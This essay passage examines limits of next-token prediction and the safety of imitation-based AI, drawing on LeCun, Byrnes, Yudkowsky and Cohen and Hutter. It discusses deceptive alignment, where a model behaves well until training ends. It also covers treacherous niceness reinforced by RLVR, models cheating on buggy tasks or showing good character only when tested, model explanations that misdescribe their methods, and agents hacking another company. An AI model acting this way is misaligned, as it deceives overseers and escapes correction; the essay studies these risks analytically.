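LeCun uses the term "world model" for a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. Such a system can plan by imagining several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. In April 2026, LeCun said that almost no current AI agents could predict the outcomes of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

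*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that next-token prediction has the mathematical form of a JEPA in which the two "scenes" are the beginning of a document and its continuation. Both come from the same author, so the model uses part of its capacity for wording and style. The paper suggests, without proving it, that this is why language models need so much scale before their representations resemble those of vision models. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in an October 2026 study that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. These are arguments that text prediction is inefficient, but they don't show whether enough scale could make up for the inefficiency.

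World models have not yet been shown to work well in robots. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, a researcher from LeCun's company, AMI Labs, proposed combining them with faster systems that choose movements. The researcher also presented a research example in which a robot succeeded at 70% of its tasks (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*).

### What LeCun grants

In Seoul that October, LeCun conceded that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences such as mathematics and code, according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. He noted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training, as Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*. He also said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only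 replays knowledge people have already accumulated, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

He therefore judges human-level intelligence by performance in the physical world. Besides household robots, he points to driving, which a teenager can learn in a few hours of practice, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he again called language models useful but unable to reach real intelligence. He told the audience at Brown University that even with a new approach, researchers might at best be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

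The mathematical results of 2026 count against only part of this. They show that systems built on next-token prediction can surpass the best humans at some stated tasks, but LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence could still be true. The results are harder to reconcile with his compounding-error argument. One wrong step can ruin a proof or a program, so if errors simply accumulated, mathematics and code should be among the worst areas for language models, yet he now singles them out as strengths. Checkers such as Lean explain some of that success, and a robot in a kitchen has no equally reliable way to detect that it has put a glass in the wrong place.

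The robots' failures don't show that token prediction is to blame, either, because detailed records of people handling objects are much scarcer than text, and the robots also have mechanical limits. Adam Brown, LeCun's opponent in the debate, expected language models to keep improving with more data and computing power. He compared them to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produced complex abilities. He also cited Olympiad problems that models had solved without seeing them in training. This is good evidence of generalization in mathematics, but it doesn't rebut LeCun's point about physical skill.

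### Copying a learner

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes made a different argument for a limit, which would apply to mathematics as much as to robots. He accepts that a model can copy what a person knows today, but doubts that it can copy the years of learning that lead a person to new knowledge.

After training a language model, developers usually freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The frozen model can still learn from text it is given, which is called in-context learning, but it loses what it learned once that text is no longer available. Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean acquiring new knowledge and skill without end through lasting changes to the learner, which excludes notes that a model can look up.

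His main example is a thought experiment about a deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. The program starts with random weights and improves by changing them over a million rounds of play. A transformer is then trained to predict the program's moves throughout that history, and its weights are frozen. The transformer may learn to play as well as the program did at some stage. But to keep improving as the program would, it has to reproduce the effect of a long series of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.

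An ideal imitator that could consider every possible computer program would eventually find the deep Q network's own learning algorithm. A transformer can only find the best approximation that a fixed transformer can compute, and Byrnes thinks that approximation would be poor, even if the transformer could write out 10,000 steps of reasoning. He sees no practical way to know what a large learning algorithm will have learned after millions of updates except to run those updates, and running them means no longer relying on imitation.

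He then applies this to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If human geniuses lived in a sealed data center for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to work in, they would come out with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes doesn't believe that language models with frozen weights could do the same, even with an enormous context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). He imagines giving a model a huge textbook on a science wildly different from anything in its training data, and thinks it could "absolutely not" understand, criticize and build on that field. He thinks future models might well keep up with the humans if the sealed period were one minute instead of a century.

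Byrnes says his claim is not meant to show that language models are stupid or cannot scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open whether someone could build a system that keeps retraining a language model on new data. If that worked, he says, the continual learning would come from the code that gathers the data and updates the weights, not from imitation.

The disagreement is largely about how much learning can happen without weight changes. Byrnes accepts 2022 research showing that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates. Another 2022 paper, by Laskin and colleagues, comes closer to his own example. They reported that a transformer trained on the histories of programs learning by reinforcement improved at new tasks with its weights frozen. Byrnes is hesitant to take this at face value, and even if the result holds, the tasks were far smaller than a new science. The 3-SAT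 algorithm is a harder case for him, since it came from a long run that presumably left the weights unchanged. But it solved a problem in an established field using concepts people had already developed, so it falls somewhere between his minute and his century.

One commenter described a model that stores a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up later. Byrnes replied that this is not the kind of learning he means. The commenter objected that such a database could eventually hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that no one has written yet. These would not help much if, as Byrnes believes, a model cannot understand a new field from text alone. That belief is the point in dispute, and if it is wrong, a good textbook in the database might be worth years of study.

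Others expect weight updates to remove the limit. One proposal is to let a model work something out in context, train it on the result and repeat. Another commenter pointed to work from February 2026 by Sakana AI, in which a second network turns a document directly into a small set of weight changes, without the usual slow training. Byrnes found such ideas "cool" but not enough for the open-ended learning he has in mind. Instructions and notes help a model adapt quickly but can make it worse at later tasks. With some existing methods that change the weights, a model retains knowledge well but has trouble replacing outdated facts. A developer might still get past the limit by regularly retraining its models on what earlier ones have discovered, though by Byrnes's definition that would not be imitation.

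## What superhuman prediction would mean for safety

Imitation looks safe because very few people would want to wipe out humanity, and a model that does what people do should share their restraint as well as their limits. This argument is weaker for a model that predicts people better than people can, because it may reach its answers in some other way and could imitate restraint without having it. The risk depends on how such a model works inside and on what, if anything, it is trying to achieve.

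### From a different task to a different mind

Yudkowsky concluded in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, so it would be surprising if a network that learned to predict such text ended up thinking as humans do. In one of his examples, a mind gives a 20% probability to the nonsense word that a person is about to make up. The process that produces such a prediction need not resemble the person's own thinking.

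Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied the next day that human brains learn by prediction too. The visual cortex constantly predicts the signals from the eyes and changes when its predictions are wrong. Predicting the senses perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, because both would require understanding everything in the universe that can be understood. We therefore can't infer from the difficulty of the task whether a model thinks like a person. Kulveit thinks this depends on which data a system predicts, how it is built and how much computation it has, all of which could lead it towards human ways of thinking or away from them. One reason he gives to expect some similarity is that the simplest way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is often to reproduce the process behind them.

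Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve the model's task. That is true, but it doesn't support his inference that models think differently from humans. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noted that this inference depends on whether the model's task is different from a human's, not on whether it is harder. The tasks do differ. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* points out that models learn to predict logs of human thoughts, not the thoughts themselves, and more than one kind of thinking could produce the same log.

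Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, suggested that comparing two ways of using a model to forecast how a news story will turn out could help settle the matter. The model can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story. If the second way works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought, which help the model for the same reasons they help people. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a near-perfect predictor would think very differently from humans and have little use for those steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before it became that good at prediction.

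Scott Alexander compares language models with brains in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by predicting its next sensations. A child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Yet people doing a sum don't feel that they are predicting anything. Alexander was answering people who say that language models only predict and don't really think, but his point also weakens Yudkowsky's inference, because if prediction helped to produce human thought, it could produce something similar in a network.

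The comparison leaves out how people decide what to do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes observes that predicting someone's behaviour doesn't make a person want to copy it. Someone who sees an admired friend take up skateboarding may try it, but seeing a person they despise do it may put them off. In pretraining, however, learning that the next letter is "a" is the same thing as acquiring a tendency to write "a", which Byrnes calls a "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour. He thinks human-like desires and habits come with the behaviour, since they underlie it in the people who wrote the text, whereas Yudkowsky's actress can reproduce someone's kindness without feeling any.

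### Looking inside

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives direct evidence that models can use methods other than the ones people teach. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, while another computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, an explanation it had learned from human text.

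Alexander describes a stranger case from Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude must track how many characters the line already contains. It represents the count as a position on a helix in six-dimensional space and compares counts by rotating such curves. An odd mechanism like this is poor evidence of an inhuman mind, because, as Alexander adds, the brain cells that track a person's location appear to use high-dimensional doughnut shapes, which are no less odd.

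Neither study shows whether a model has goals, and a network could have harmful goals or none at all whether or not it adds the way people do. But the addition study does show that a model's explanation of how it got an answer can repeat what people usually say instead of describing what it did. The same may be true when a model describes its motives, so a sincere-sounding promise to behave well is weak evidence that it will.

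### Characters and the thing that plays them

One influential view, set out in the 2022 essay *Simulators* by a writer known as janus, is that a model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own. The essay, which a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes, compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern people, who have aims, and rocks, which don't, but the laws have no aims themselves. Similarly, a model predicts how a text will continue, and the text may contain characters who want things. If a character lies, it doesn't follow that the model is trying to deceive anyone. On this view, turning a base model into an assistant mostly changes which character it plays.

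Yudkowsky wrote that models are predictors, not simulators, but janus replied that a predictor becomes a simulator as soon as a program samples from it repeatedly. They disagree about whether a model producing a character is more like an actress, who may have her own reasons for taking the part, or like physics, which has no reasons for anything. A reviewer noted that Yudkowsky's post doesn't settle this, since it shows that the training task is prediction but gives little evidence about what the trained network is.

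The simulator view would not make models harmless even if it were right. A character with bad aims can do damage if the model's output controls a bank account or a computer. Kulveit (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, described language models as unusual agents that lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. He expected that loop to close soon, and warned that a model might then acquire a drive to reduce its prediction errors by changing the world. For example, a forecaster who has predicted that a bank will fail can make the forecast come true by starting a rumour.

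### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025; draft online by April 2024) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of humans would be unlikely to cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human in both respects. Training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people, so any account of how it would end up killing them needs careful support at every step.

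Nobody has ever held such power, so there is no data on what a person would do with it. The argument is therefore more convincing about extinction than about tyranny, which many people have attempted on a smaller scale.

A model can imitate people well on average and still sometimes take actions that no person would. Suppose it makes a million decisions and each time gives such actions a total probability of 0.1%. This raises its loss by only about 0.0014 bits per decision, but it will take such an action about 1,000 times. Most of these actions would be harmless nonsense. A takeover would need many coordinated steps, and isolated errors are unlikely to add up to one unless something in the network coordinates them.

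An inner optimizer is a part of a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the training goal. Cohen and Hutter respond to several arguments that an inner optimizer would arise and take over.

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a good predictor has to decide what to think about. The part that makes these decisions aims to predict accurately, and it might see that controlling humanity and its resources would help. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part needs beliefs about what its actions affect. The simplest belief that fits its experience is that they affect only the current computation, up to when the prediction is output. It may know a lot about Earth, since it has to predict people who live there. But to see its choices as a way to influence Earth, it would need an additional theory connecting them to a physical computer and the outside world,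 and nothing it has observed supports that theory.

This reply works best for a model that makes predictions and never sees their effects. An AI agent that runs a command and reads the result has plenty of evidence that its output changes things. Each prediction may still be a self-contained computation, but the agent's plans extend over thousands of them.

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a model able to simulate a person planning how to reach a goal must contain the ability to do that planning itself. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability would be dangerous. A planning routine must be given a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and it returns only a plan. If it plans how to manufacture computers by sending emails, no computers are made until something sends the emails. Imitation also requires planning of the human kind, which Cohen and Hutter describe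 as fairly good and a bit lazy, rather than a search for the best possible plan using every available resource. When developers connect a model to an email account, it can send the emails, but the plan should still be one that the imitated person might have made.

The most widely discussed worry, deceptive alignment, comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In the version that Cohen and Hutter consider, an inner optimizer with its own goal understands that training will change it if it predicts badly. It therefore imitates people well until training ends, and pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, not imitation. They then make two objections:

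- The inner optimizer would have no reason to believe in a future after training. Training selects it only for its help with the current prediction, and a belief in a world that lasts beyond the next weight update doesn't improve that prediction.
- Training would wear it away. Some other part of the network must be working out what a human would do, and the inner optimizer's only contribution is to approve the result. "A rock could do that," they write. Weight updates would tend to put the optimizer's share of the network to better use, and it could not prevent this, because its only choice is whether to approve.

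Cohen and Hutter say the second objection is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The part that plans and the part that imitates might share most of their weights, though Cohen and Hutter expect the pressure to remain. The first objection is harder to apply to a model trained on internet text. It has to predict many articles about how developers train and deploy AI, so it has the relevant facts, although training may not lead it to apply them to itself.

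### Asking for someone abler than any human

The main argument compares a model with the people it imitates. It is less clear what happens when a user asks for someone better than all of them, as in Sutskever's question about a person with great insight, wisdom and capability. Cohen and Hutter consider a related case, in which a model continues a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world. They argue that a human author doesn't know how to do that, so neither the story nor a good imitation of it will contain a plan that works.

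The answer is convincing only because the model remains as limited as the author. If the model did work out what a much more capable being would do, there would be no human behaviour to compare with the result, so the argument from indistinguishability would no longer apply. The result might well still be safe, because a person much better at mathematics than anyone alive could have ordinary human motives. But its safety would depend on how the model extrapolates character, which training on real people doesn't test.

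A user can also get unusual behaviour by specifying a result. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noted that texts often give the outcome before the events, and suggested that a good enough predictor of chess games might play at a superhuman level if the text began by announcing that White wins. Another commenter doubted this, because the model would still be matching patterns in human games. The probabilities follow Bayes' rule:

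P(action | outcome) = P(action) × P(outcome | action) / P(outcome)

When an outcome is rare enough, how likely each kind of person is to achieve it can matter much more than how common that kind of person is. Suppose that 99.9% of company founders are honest and have a one-in-a-million chance of spectacular success, while 0.1% cheat and have a 10% chance. About 99% of those who succeed are then cheats. Given text that begins with the success, a perfect predictor will therefore nearly always describe a cheat, even though the typical founder in its data is honest. This is still human behaviour, and it doesn't suggest extinction. But the average person's decency provides less protection as users ask for more extraordinary results.

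### Byrnes's two ways to superintelligence

Byrnes believes that every route to superintelligence loses the safety of imitation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he starts from the fact that random actions almost never produce a new company or a new science, so an AI that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions. He thinks only two ways work in practice. One is imitating people who know what to do. The other is consequentialism, by which he means wanting certain things to happen and searching for actions that bring them about.

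Byrnes sees the danger in the search, because it favours whatever works. If such a system aims to make a person happy, forcibly drugging them becomes a candidate plan. A rule against lying would lead it only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says that people who built reinforcement learning and planning systems before language models became dominant know this from experience. He does not object to ruthless search in a program that plays chess or designs chips.

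He therefore sees two possible futures. In the first, language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation. He expects that such models would never get far beyond what people have written, and that some other kind of AI would become superintelligent through consequentialism. In the second, developers find a way to make language models superintelligent, which he thinks would require adding the same consequentialism. Either way, he expects the resulting AI to be ruthless unless someone invents a method to prevent it. He thinks the other kind of AI will come first, but says the order hardly matters for safety.

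*Foom & Doom 2* describes how language models could move gradually in this direction. Byrnes divides a model's behaviour after pretraining into three kinds: niceness that lasts, niceness that turns to betrayal when an opportunity comes, and incoherent or grumpy behaviour. Lasting niceness is far more common than the treacherous kind, because people who are nice in internet text usually stay nice. Training on human ratings then removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behaviour, but it doesn't change the ratio of lasting to treacherous niceness, because raters can't tell them apart. RLVR rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes expects this to shift the ratio towards treachery.

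He gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented to show how this could work. Suppose the shares after pretraining are 50% lasting niceness, 1% treacherous niceness and 49% everything else. Removing everything else leaves about 98% lasting and 2% treacherous niceness, still a ratio of 50 to 1. If each round of RLVR then favours the treacherous kind by 10%, the two are equal after about 41 rounds. If treachery gives no advantage on the training tasks, the ratio stays at 50 to 1.

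The argument depends on whether training rewards dishonesty. Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones, which is suggestive but informal evidence. He also notes that early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. He expects developers to fix these bugs but doubts that they can completely remove the incentive to cheat.

Developers often try to limit such changes by penalizing a model for departing from its base model's probabilities. The penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, not on how harmful the actions are. If the base model would do something one time in a thousand and the trained model always does it, the penalty is about 10 bits, whether or not the action is harmful. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that staying close to a purely predictive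 model does not reliably keep a system safe. In an unfamiliar situation, what a person would do is uncertain, so a good predictor has to assign some probability to strange actions, and reinforcement learning can select for those actions.

This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's confidence in imitators, because they write that AI agents trained to plan competently over the long term do pose a serious risk of extinction. It is unclear how much of today's models' capability still comes from imitation, though Byrnes thinks most of it does. If reinforcement learning was essential to a result such as the 3-SAT algorithm, then by his reasoning the model that produced it had already lost some of the safety of imitation.

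### Could human motives survive?

One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* put the chance above 50% that developers could build a model that pursues outcomes as a good scientist or entrepreneur does, with moral principles that rule out dangerous methods. Developers would first train the model to have this character, then keep reinforcing it as the model learned. The commenter was a little less confident about superintelligence.

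Byrnes replied that the lasting changes that continual learning requires need some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, or errors will pile up. That standard amounts to an objective, and as the model learns more from it, the niceness of pretraining becomes diluted. If the niceness comes only from an initial stage, that stage makes up 10% of all training after nine times as much further training, and 1% after 99 times as much. But if developers devote a tenth of all later training to character, which is essentially what the commenter proposed, its share never falls below a tenth. Even a fixed share of training doesn't guarantee that character will keep its influence on the model's behavior, because the model might learn to show good character in the situations where developers test for it and to win by any means elsewhere.

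The commenter also thought that Byrnes had left out some kinds of learning. People revise their beliefs after many small surprises, which involves neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal, and they interpret those surprises using values they already hold. Humans are the best evidence that an agent can pursue outcomes without being ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and credits the social instincts that evolution gave people. He is working on how to build an equivalent into an AI, which he considers an unsolved problem. It is still unclear whether a model could instead acquire a lasting equivalent from human text.

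### Why LeCun is not worried

LeCun agrees with Byrnes that imitating text will not lead to human-level intelligence, but draws a much more comforting conclusion. According to The Decoder, he argued in a 2025 debate with Adam Brown that AI becomes dangerous only when it is autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't truly plan. For the more capable systems he hopes to build, he proposed fixed objectives and guardrails that rule out certain actions, much as evolved inhibitions restrain people. *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he said such systems should be safe by design, whereas language models depend on fine-tuning.

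LeCun was no more worried in October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about a series of incidents, including OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. According to 박, he said in Seoul later in October that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly become powerful enough to rule humanity.

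Better sandboxes would probably have prevented some of these incidents, and gradual progress would give people time to learn from other incidents. But agents that can break into another company's systems can evidently carry out some kind of plan, which weakens the argument that language models are safe because they cannot plan. If the agents did what their developers asked, but in ways the developers did not intend, they behaved much as Byrnes expects systems that pursue outcomes to behave.

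LeCun's proposed design raises the same concern more directly, since it would choose actions by searching for those that best meet an objective. A guardrail helps only if it covers what its designers meant, and a capable search will find any gap they left. Byrnes has argued that LeCun's plan leaves this problem unsolved. If both are right that imitation can take AI only so far, systems that go further will need something other than imitation to restrain them, and LeCun is much more confident than Byrnes that engineers will know how to provide it.
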